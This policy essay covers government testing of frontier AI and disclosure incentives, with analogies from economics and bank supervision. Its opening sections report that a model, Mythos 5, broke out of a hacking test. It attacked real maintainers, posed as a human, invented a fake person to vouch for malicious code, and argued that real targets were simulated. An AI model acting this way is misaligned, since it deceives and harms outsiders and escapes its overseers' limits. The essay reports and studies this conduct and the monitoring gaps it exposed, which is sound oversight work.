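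Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the model next submitted the malicious code as a proposed change and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the model's code in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers that it was dangerous. Mythos 5 then invented another person to vouch for the change. It was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its computing budget. They never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

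The faulty instructions explain only part of this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. But UK AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

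UK AISI discovered the unauthorised activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The activity had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and published their report a week later.

Unusually, the evaluator held the evidence and the developer had to ask for it, because the runs had taken place on UK AISI's systems. In its first statement, reported by Axios, Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from the institute. The two then agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. Each published its own analysis on 23 October.

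### Two investigations of one transcript

Both teams wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real, and whether knowing this would have stopped it. They replayed the run from various points with altered information, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's results. On a long task, the software around a model periodically has it summarise its work so far, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the run as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four such additions, the model would usually agree, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task,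 it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model's drive to finish its task influences its conclusions about the facts.

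Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a different approach, in which Anthropic replayed the run from different points. Bot Mutiny gives the figures. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might hurt real people. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up.

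The apparent disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic about whether a warning helps is probably a matter of timing. UK AISI intervened after the model had settled on its plan, and its results resemble those from Anthropic's later replays. Recognising the harm seems to matter a great deal before the model makes its plan and very little afterwards. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic's early replays changed the model's own thoughts, while UK AISI changed the facts in its summary. Still, someone who read only one of the reports could easily have drawn the wrong lesson about when to warn a model.

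UK AISI and Anthropic also each had information the other lacked. UK AISI tested models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and found that six of the seven in its replays often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. But it did not know how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so its evidence for the motivated-reasoning theory is indirect, as its researchers concede. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, the sibling model it sells to the public, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. UK AISI had tested with such safeguards off, so it could not confirm this from its runs.

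Most of the documented changes were at UK AISI. It stopped giving models internet access in tests of this kind until it has stronger controls, and began building monitoring that can interrupt a run. By early August it had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 was already available to invited customers before the test, so the findings came too late to affect that release.

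METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident independently. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's July search of its test runs had missed. The set contained another case, from January, of a Claude model breaking into a real system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

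### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. UK AISI cannot tell whether it did, because the newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs.

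Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well only because it suspects a test, and so look safer than it is. It may also look more dangerous than it is if it believes its surroundings are simulated and does things it would never do to real people. Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. UK AISI left Astra out of its replays of the July incident for this reason.

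The researchers recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 made much the same claim about people who did exist. Good conduct is harder to trust. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. One of the four was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had supplied before release. The result is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way when sure nobody was testing them, and Souly and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the study's limits.

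More realistic simulations would help, and UK AISI is working on them. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could also try suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested and checking whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

### Too little time and money

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. By UK AISI's 2024 timings, a few days is only enough for automated tests. The institute described these tests as low in accuracy and unlikely to show the most a model can do, and it warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days, which would cover the first two tiers of tests but might not be enough for the most thorough ones.

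A short test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them, because a determined user can spend months with the model, while evaluators must stop when their testing period ends. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as such a user could.

Good tests are also getting more expensive. Many models now score so highly on the standard hacking tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would buy only 100 to 200 of them. Staff time is also scarce. Six researchers signed UK AISI's October report, which dealt mainly with one model's conduct in one run and came out twelve weeks after the alert.

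Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies give access voluntarily and testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

### What repeated testing adds

Evaluators can reply that they know more than a single test shows. UK AISI runs the same tasks on successive models, which gives it a baseline for each new one, and it considers this repetition essential for tracking how abilities and safeguards change. It can also compare different companies' models with the safeguards off and the full reasoning visible, which a rival developer normally cannot do.

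The October report supports this. Anthropic could show that its newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5. UK AISI could show that OpenAI's models attacked too, and did so more often with each release, from none of the simulated runs with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. It also found a possible reason for the increase. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model that could overcome them might well have attacked. OpenAI could have measured this trend in its own models, but it would not have known that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 held back for the same reason, or that Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, attacked far more often.

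Evaluators gain more of this knowledge with every test, even if they have only a short time with each model. It helps them detect patterns much more than explain them. To find out why Mythos 5.1 attacked so much less than Mythos 5, UK AISI would probably have to see what Anthropic changed in training.

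## When does a developer have reason to be candid with its examiner?

Testing alone seldom shows why a model behaves as it does, so evaluators need information from developers, including information that makes the developers look bad. Some staff will share it because they think it is right to do so. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a purely self-interested firm would share it too. Their answer depends largely on whether the listener can check what the firm reports and how often the two will deal with each other again.

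### Results that can be checked

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The buyer can count them after the sale, so the seller does not lie, but he can be vague. He could truthfully say that a box of fifty has "at least six apples." Grossman argues that a sensible buyer who hears this will expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Likewise, the buyer will assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

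Suppose that every developer runs the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, and that evaluators know this and can verify disclosed scores. A developer with 95 will disclose its score so that evaluators don't mistake it for a worse one. Once all the developers in the nineties have disclosed, the best of the rest, with perhaps 89, will do the same to avoid being grouped with those below it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by disclosing.

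Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a game-theoretic version of the argument and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. He also pointed out that the argument relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both the report and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Milgrom then considered a buyer who can examine only a few pieces of evidence. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose a developer has 20 test scores spread evenly from 5 to 100, and an evaluator has time to examine three. The best three average 95, but all 20 average about 53. An evaluator with a few days per model is in this position, and would do better to get a list of the tests and pick three itself.

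In both papers the buyer responds to silence by paying less. A government evaluator pays nothing and cannot hold up a release, so its suspicions do a developer little harm unless somebody else acts on them. Customers might, but they would have to hear about them first, and CAISI has had to stop publishing its reports on advanced models. Officials with other powers might also act, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted two Anthropic models.

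### Results that may not exist

Unravelling also fails if the evaluator is unsure whether the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the business. One explanation is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news can pass for one with no news.

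*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates the general equation behind this idea. The equation is simple if a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that with probability q the developer has a test result that reveals the model's safety, and that otherwise it has no result and cannot prove that it has none. The developer wants the evaluator's estimate of the model's safety to be as high as possible, so it discloses any result above some threshold t and hides any result below it.

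Developers with no result have models of average safety 1/2, while those hiding a result have models of average safety t/2. The evaluator cannot tell them apart and has to form one estimate for every silent developer, which is the average of the two groups weighted by their size. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so that estimate must equal t:

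t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

This rearranges to:

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | Results it hides | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 90% |

When q reaches 1, the threshold t falls to 0 and unravelling returns. An access agreement can raise q by naming particular tests and requiring the developer to run them before release. The evaluator then knows that the results exist, and the developer can hide only very bad ones without arousing suspicion. Dye later found, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that the threshold also falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. Even a log of which tests a developer has run, without the scores, should therefore make the developer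 more forthcoming.

Raising q only part of the way helps less than the second column suggests. About 21% of all developers are hiding something at q = 0.5, and 22% are at q = 0.9, because more of them have something to hide. The share drops to 9% at q = 0.99. A testing requirement that developers nearly always follow therefore reduces hiding much more than one they usually follow.

Named tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Similarly, Grossman argues that a buyer who knows which facts matter can ask for them, and will infer from a refusal that the answer is unfavorable. A general legal duty to disclose is more useful when the buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with a house that could have any of a thousand defects.

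A developer may also have an innocent reason to withhold a good result, such as keeping a training method from competitors. Grossman concedes that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues model this cost as known only to the firm, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or a valuable secret. They fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and estimated that the cost was high on average and varied widely. Strong confidentiality terms would lower the cost for AI developers and so make their silence more suspicious.

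### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what developers tell evaluators is harder to check than a test score. A researcher might say that the company searched thoroughly for signs of deception, or that a strange result was probably a fluke. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose again that a model's safety lies between 0 and 1. The evaluator wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the estimate to be too high by b. If b is 0.05, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.60 wants the evaluator to believe 0.65. It cannot achieve this by stating an exact number, because it would have a reason to exaggerate more if the evaluator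 corrected for exaggeration. It would have a reason to say 0.65 to an evaluator who took its number at face value, and 0.70 to one who subtracted 0.05.

Broad categories work better, because a developer that exaggerates has to jump to a category that is much too high. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for this case. Each category is 4b wider than the one below it, and N categories are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. At b = 0.05, the most informative arrangement has three categories, say "poor", "fair" and "good", with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. The evaluator's best estimates for them are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A developer right at the upper cut would like the evaluator to believe 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong label.

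An evaluator who hears "good" therefore learns only that the model is in the top 53% of the scale. Bad news is more precise, since "poor" covers only the bottom 13%. As b grows, there are fewer categories, and at b = 0.25 or more the developer's words convey no information.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game frequently reveal more than the theory predicts. They had eight language models play the developer's part, and the models also revealed far more than predicted, mostly by stating the true number plus b. The listener could recover the truth by subtracting b. An evaluator could do this with a real developer only if it knew how much the developer exaggerated, and that amount probably changes. The developer's and evaluator's interests may be close during a research project and far apart in the week before a major release, when the evaluator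 most needs the information.

Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty when a product's quality is hard to verify but its failures are easy to see. Buyers can then infer that a seller who offers less than full cover has a lower-quality product. A developer could similarly promise to withdraw a model if outsiders found a universal jailbreak, and an evaluator could be suspicious of a developer that refused. But this works only for failures that the developer can remedy afterwards, and no company could repair the damage from a pandemic.

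### Dealing with the same people again

A developer that misleads an evaluator about one model may suffer for it at the next release. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. A developer can have a similar reason to be candid, because an evaluator that trusts it may warn it of flaws early, give it advice from people with access to intelligence, and agree more quickly on what to test.

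Suppose such benefits are worth $20 million to a developer at each release, and it values each future release at 80% of the one before. Its good standing from the next release onwards is then worth 20 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or $80 million. If concealment is always discovered and ends the relationship, the developer will conceal a problem only when doing so is worth more than $80 million. If concealment is discovered half the time, the threshold falls to $40 million.

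One very valuable release can therefore remove a developer's reason to be candid. A developer that expects to earn an extra $500 million by releasing a month before its rivals has little reason to protect good standing worth $80 million. A company that is short of cash, or believes its next model will decide the race, also has little reason to protect its standing, because it cares less about later releases. If it values each release at half of the one before, its good standing is worth only $20 million.

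Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that a regulator in a long relationship with a firm should play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first, punishing the firm if it cheats, and forgiving it once it complies again. They want the regulator to have penalties ranging from mild ones that it uses often to severe ones that it hardly ever uses, such as taking away a licence. Because the severe penalties exist, the regulator can usually get its way by persuasion.

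The theory allows that firms may care about more than money. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections of nursing homes, mines and drug companies. He found that the same manager could be greedy on one occasion and conscientious on another, and that punishing managers who were acting conscientiously tended to make them resentful. Ayres and Braithwaite think tit-for-tat suits both motives. They concede that some managers behave responsibly only until enough money is at stake, and that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator meets only once. A developer is in nearly the same position as that firm when one release matters more to it than all its later ones.

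Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* page lists studies he considers evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. But he advocates the approach, so his own list is a weak basis for judging it, and AI evaluators face two particular difficulties. The first is detecting when a firm has cheated, which tit-for-tat requires. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what such theories offer regulators who struggle with detection and resources. The second is that the evaluators have almost no penalties to impose, since they would lose their own access if they walked away.

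*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies agreements that last even though both sides could reopen them, and finds that the listener gets the larger share of the gains from truth-telling. This is less encouraging for evaluators than it first appears, because the listener in the model makes the decision that both sides care about, whereas the developer decides whether to release a frontier model.

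### When a fine deters

Parliament or Congress could fine developers that conceal test results. The fine would deter a developer motivated purely by money only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeded what the developer gained by concealing the results.

Suppose that reporting a problem would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $50 million. If evaluators catch one concealment in ten, a fine of $200 million has an expected cost of only $20 million, so the developer stays silent. To change that, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, or evaluators would have to keep the $200 million fine and raise the detection rate above 25%, perhaps by inspecting records at random. If the law capped fines below $50 million, as it easily might, even certain detection would not make reporting the less expensive choice.

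Evaluators can also reduce what a developer gains by staying silent. Suppose they respond to an honest report by agreeing on a $10 million fix instead of insisting on a month's delay. Silence then saves the developer only $10 million, so the $200 million fine, with its expected cost of $20 million, is sufficient. How evaluators treat developers that report problems may therefore matter as much as how they treat those that hide them. But this leniency has a limit, because an evaluator that overlooks every reported problem is colluding with the firm.

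The calculation probably understates deterrence for some companies. Ayres and Braithwaite report earlier interviews with executives whose corporations had been through public scandals. The executives cared deeply about their own and their companies' reputations, even though the scandals rarely did serious financial damage.

### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

Defenders of voluntary terms can argue that evaluators most need the facts they would never think to ask for. For example, no official would have known to ask Google whether it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. An engineer might mention such a mistake in a friendly technical conversation. If the evaluator makes a legal demand instead, the company's lawyers will take charge and answer only the exact question, and engineers will learn to put less in writing.

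Ayres and Braithwaite's research supports much of this. They argue that an agency that punishes as a first resort teaches an industry to resist. Firms exploit loopholes, the government writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors spend their time in court. Rules also go out of date quickly where technology changes fast, so persuasion matters more there. One nursing home administrator got on well with the visiting inspectors but complained that nurses from another agency "always assume the worst". Braithwaite often saw for-profit nursing homes agree to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted.

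Grossman identifies a different danger in legally requiring a seller to disclose everything material. If buyers can sue over anything left out, the seller will disclose an enormous amount to protect itself. The buyer then has to search through it, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal quality. A developer that sent evaluators several hundred million raw transcripts would comply fully with such a rule while telling them very little.

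But the nursing home evidence also supports the case for compulsion. When researchers asked managers why they had agreed to costly changes, a common answer was "because it is the law". The homes had a legal duty that inspectors enforced gently, whereas most AI developers have no duty to show evaluators anything. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who judged from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the 5% faced a credible threat. These are one administrator's impressions, but they suggest that a credible threat deters dishonest firms and also reassures honest ones.

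Lawyers get involved under voluntary terms too. Companies negotiate confidentiality clauses and limits on what outsiders may examine, as OpenAI did with the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. A government could also have the power to demand information but rely on conversation nearly all the time, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

The case for voluntary terms is strongest for problems that are easy to fix, like the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because developers benefit from learning about them. There is much less public evidence on whether developers volunteer findings that could delay a major release, and outsiders would not normally hear about any findings they withheld.

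### What the developer does not know

Some of the simplifications in these models fit AI badly. The models mostly put safety on a single scale and assume that the developer wants everyone to think its AI model is near the top. But a high score on a hacking test alarms an evaluator and attracts a company that wants to find flaws in its own software, so a developer may publish a result that the theory implies it would hide. The models also treat the developer as one person, but Ayres and Braithwaite describe regulators who expected the worst when one manager was on duty and could settle things easily with his colleague.

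The most serious problem is the assumption that the developer knows the truth. Grossman's buyer can draw conclusions from silence because he knows the seller has counted the apples. AI developers often have not checked, as OpenAI found when it went back over its training records after the Hugging Face incident. A developer's silence may mean it has found nothing, and a sincere assurance may be wrong.

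If the law punishes only the concealment of known results, a developer can also avoid punishment by not running the test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who first decides whether to gather evidence and then whether to show it. In its main worked example, the sender gathers evidence only if the cost of gathering it is low enough and the cost of certifying it is neither too high nor too low. Requiring named tests helps here too, because the developer can no longer choose to remain ignorant of those results.

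Even then, poor elicitation or evaluation awareness may make the result wrong. The developer would report a reassuring score in good faith, and an evaluator who repeated the test would probably get the same score.

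## Does examination at the examiner's discretion make banks safer?

Economic models can suggest when a firm has reason to be candid, but the best evidence of how well examination works in practice comes from banks, which the US government has examined since the 1860s. Bank examiners are in a similar position to government evaluators of AI, except that bank examiners have legal powers. A bank is complicated, and the most important facts about it, such as whether its borrowers are likely to repay, are in its own files. Examiners deal with the same bank for years and keep most of their judgements secret. A bank's collapse also hurts people with no stake in it, so examiners want it to take fewer risks than its managers might choose.

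### How an examination works

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. State banking departments supervise the banks they charter, together with either the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

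Every bank files a standard set of accounts, the Call Report, each quarter. Examiners also visit most banks every 12 or 18 months to check the accounts, read loan files and meet managers. The average visit lasts about a month. Banks with assets of $10 billion or more may be examined continuously, and the largest have their own teams of examiners all year round.

The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium or block a merger. Bad ratings are rare. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that 89% of ratings in force between 2000 and 2023 were a 1 or a 2.

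When examiners find a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that describes the problem and sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank draws up a plan, and the examiners approve it and track the bank's progress. If the bank is slow to act, its supervisor can issue a public order, restrict its growth or dividends, or fine it (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*).

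Unlike the public orders, ratings and matters requiring attention are confidential supervisory information, which a bank generally may not reveal to investors or customers. Secrecy lets bankers speak more freely and avoids the panic that a leaked bad rating might cause, but it also makes the examiners' work hard for outsiders to check. Each of the four main studies below had at least one author who worked for the Federal Reserve, and three of the studies used confidential data. Few independent researchers could repeat the work, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

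Examiners' discretion has recently become narrower, and the research so far describes the older system. A rule that the OCC and FDIC adopted in August 2026 defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", a legal ground for enforcement, mainly by whether it is likely to do material financial harm. The rule, effective 2 November, also sets uniform standards for matters requiring attention, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC (2026) says the rule ranks financial risks above concerns about a bank's policies, processes and paperwork. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

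### When the supervisors left

Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would misleadingly suggest that supervision makes banks riskier. Hirtle and colleagues found that banks rated 3 or worse got two to three times as many hours of attention as highly rated ones. Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their health.

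A badly managed office move provided one such case. Savings and loan associations were lenders that specialised in home mortgages, and their supervisors worked from regional offices. In September 1983 the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors were left to cover almost 500 institutions. A few years later, three institutions per supervisor was considered the normal limit. Although the rules did not change, examinations per institution fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day.

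*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered savings institutions in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Relative to the others, the district's institutions raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Savings institutions' net worth was then only about 3.5% of their assets, so modest losses on these investments could have ruined many of them. The district's institutions also grew 15% to 21% more than the others.

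Their reported capital ratios improved slightly because they made more use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which counted as capital under the rules but would have done little to absorb losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other districts. Early in 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for a six-week burst of examinations, and the rise in risk-taking stopped when the staff arrived.

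These results show the effect of supervision only if the district's institutions would otherwise have behaved like those elsewhere. The obvious alternative explanation is the Texas oil and property boom. But Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. They also found no increase in risk at similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors. This is their most convincing check, because a local boom would have tempted those banks to take more risk too.

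However, supervision nearly vanished in this case, just after Congress had allowed savings institutions into unfamiliar kinds of lending. The study therefore provides little evidence of how having 10% more or fewer examiners would affect an ordinary bank. Its estimate of 24 extra failures, costing the insurance fund $5.4 billion, is also less certain than its findings on risk, because the researchers calculated the failures from the link between risky assets and failure in other districts rather than observing them directly.

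*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, reports similar evidence from a later set of office closures. Banks whose regulator had shut its nearby field offices paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. The researchers conclude that moving from on-site to off-site supervision can increase risk. AI evaluators also work mostly off-site, and they lack the standard accounts that an off-site bank examiner can read.

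### More attention for the same kind of bank

Hirtle and colleagues studied a less drastic difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A mid-sized bank can therefore rank among the largest in one district but not in another. Supervisors' timesheets showed that roughly the five largest banks in each district got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

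The researchers matched each of these top banks with two similar banks from other districts, where they ranked lower, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' earnings were about 40% less volatile, and their share of bad loans was about 25% lower. The gap in bad loans widened in downturns, when failures do the most damage. Profits and growth did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the extra attention reduced either. In a second comparison, which allowed for differences between districts, the top banks' earnings were again less volatile, but the average difference in bad loans was not statistically significant.

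Attention explains the result only if ranking high in a district doesn't make a bank safer in some other way. A locally dominant bank might, for example, face less competition and so have less need to lend to risky borrowers. The researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in a further test, on recent profits and market value. The findings held up, but the researchers concede that they cannot entirely rule out such explanations. They also could not include the very largest banks, which had no match. The biggest top bank in the comparison had assets of just under $100 billion.

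The top banks did not receive significantly more matters requiring attention, or worse ratings, so much of the effect may have come from ordinary conversation. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may support a bank's own risk managers against colleagues who want quick profits, or pass on good practice from other banks, but their data cannot show which. An effect from conversation would fit Ayres and Braithwaite's view that regulators can mostly rely on persuasion if they have severe penalties in reserve.

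### Stricter examiners

The effect of an examination also depends on who carries it out. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. Both groups used the same rules and scale, and they differed most over management quality, which leaves the most room for judgement.

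When the stricter federal examiners were in charge, banks responded by reporting more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, although the changes were small. Some began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before a federal visit.

The comparison is fair if the timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, which is plausible because the law largely fixed it. But only banks rated 1 or 2 stay in the rotation, so the study leaves out those already in serious trouble. The study also cannot show which examiners were right. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, which suggests that the federal examiners were more accurate, but a weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures, since Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high.

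Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study how stricter examination affects banks in a crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination next and others for a state one, and the two groups had looked similar until then. The banks that got stricter examiners admitted more losses, paid lower dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail. This is a very large effect, since only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed.

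Extra failures can count as a success, because a bank usually fails when its supervisors decide to close it, and an insolvent bank that stays open has a strong incentive to take big risks with its remaining assets. Among banks that failed, those under strict supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The saving was about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average failure cost of 23%. Some of this saving may have come from strict examiners closing banks that were in better shape to begin with.

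Strictness had a drawback, because these banks also lent less during the recession, even to businesses, which had lower default rates. The effect on lending may be different outside a crisis. Correia and colleagues cite Granja and Leuz, who studied the closure of a supervisor of savings institutions and found that supervision could improve management and then increase lending.

### What examiners find out

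Examination also changes what outsiders can see about a bank. Correia and colleagues found that in the quarter after an examination, 7% of all banks lowered the equity figures they had already filed, compared with 30% of banks within a year of failure. These corrections accounted for nearly half of the fall in failing banks' reported capital over their last five years. Correia and colleagues also cite a study from Italy, which found that banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected inspections, presumably because the inspections exposed loans that were already bad.

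The ratings predict near-term trouble well. About 30% of banks rated 5 fail within three years, compared with almost none of those rated 1 or 2. The ratings can identify about 75% of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of healthy banks. Supervisors are partly predicting their own decisions, since they choose when to close a bank. Over longer periods, simple measures from banks' accounts predict failure better than the ratings do. The ratings also miss some serious failures, such as that of Silicon Valley Bank, which was rated 2 before it collapsed in March 2023.

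### Is discretion what makes the difference?

These studies give good evidence that supervision reduces risk beyond what written rules achieve, because the rules were the same for the banks being compared. They do not compare examiners who use their judgement with examiners who follow a checklist.

The Dallas case comes closest to answering this question. Two kinds of official oversaw savings institutions. Examiners checked the books for breaches of the rules and could not question what an asset was worth. Supervisors visited institutions, judged their managers and assets, and pressed their boards for changes. Those who resigned were mainly supervisors, which suggests that judgement mattered. But the number of examinations also fell, so the effect of losing the supervisors' judgement can't be separated from the effect of having fewer examinations.

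A bank's rating also depends partly on who leads the examination, according to a 2024 study cited by Correia and colleagues. In a discussion of two recent papers on ratings, Tomy (2026) still asks how to measure examiners' discretion and what effects it has.

### What AI evaluators lack

The effects in banking may depend on conditions that AI testing does not share.

| Condition | Bank examiners | Government AI evaluators |
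|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Legal power to examine all of a bank's affairs | Access by agreement, mostly to models |
| Standard accounts | The same quarterly report from every bank | No common format for safety results |
| Comparable firms | About 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023 | Five developers with announced US agreements by May 2026 |
| Record of failures | About 550 in the same period | Some incidents, and no agreed definition of failure |
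| Credible sanction | Private demands, then public orders, fines or closure | None in the published US agreements |

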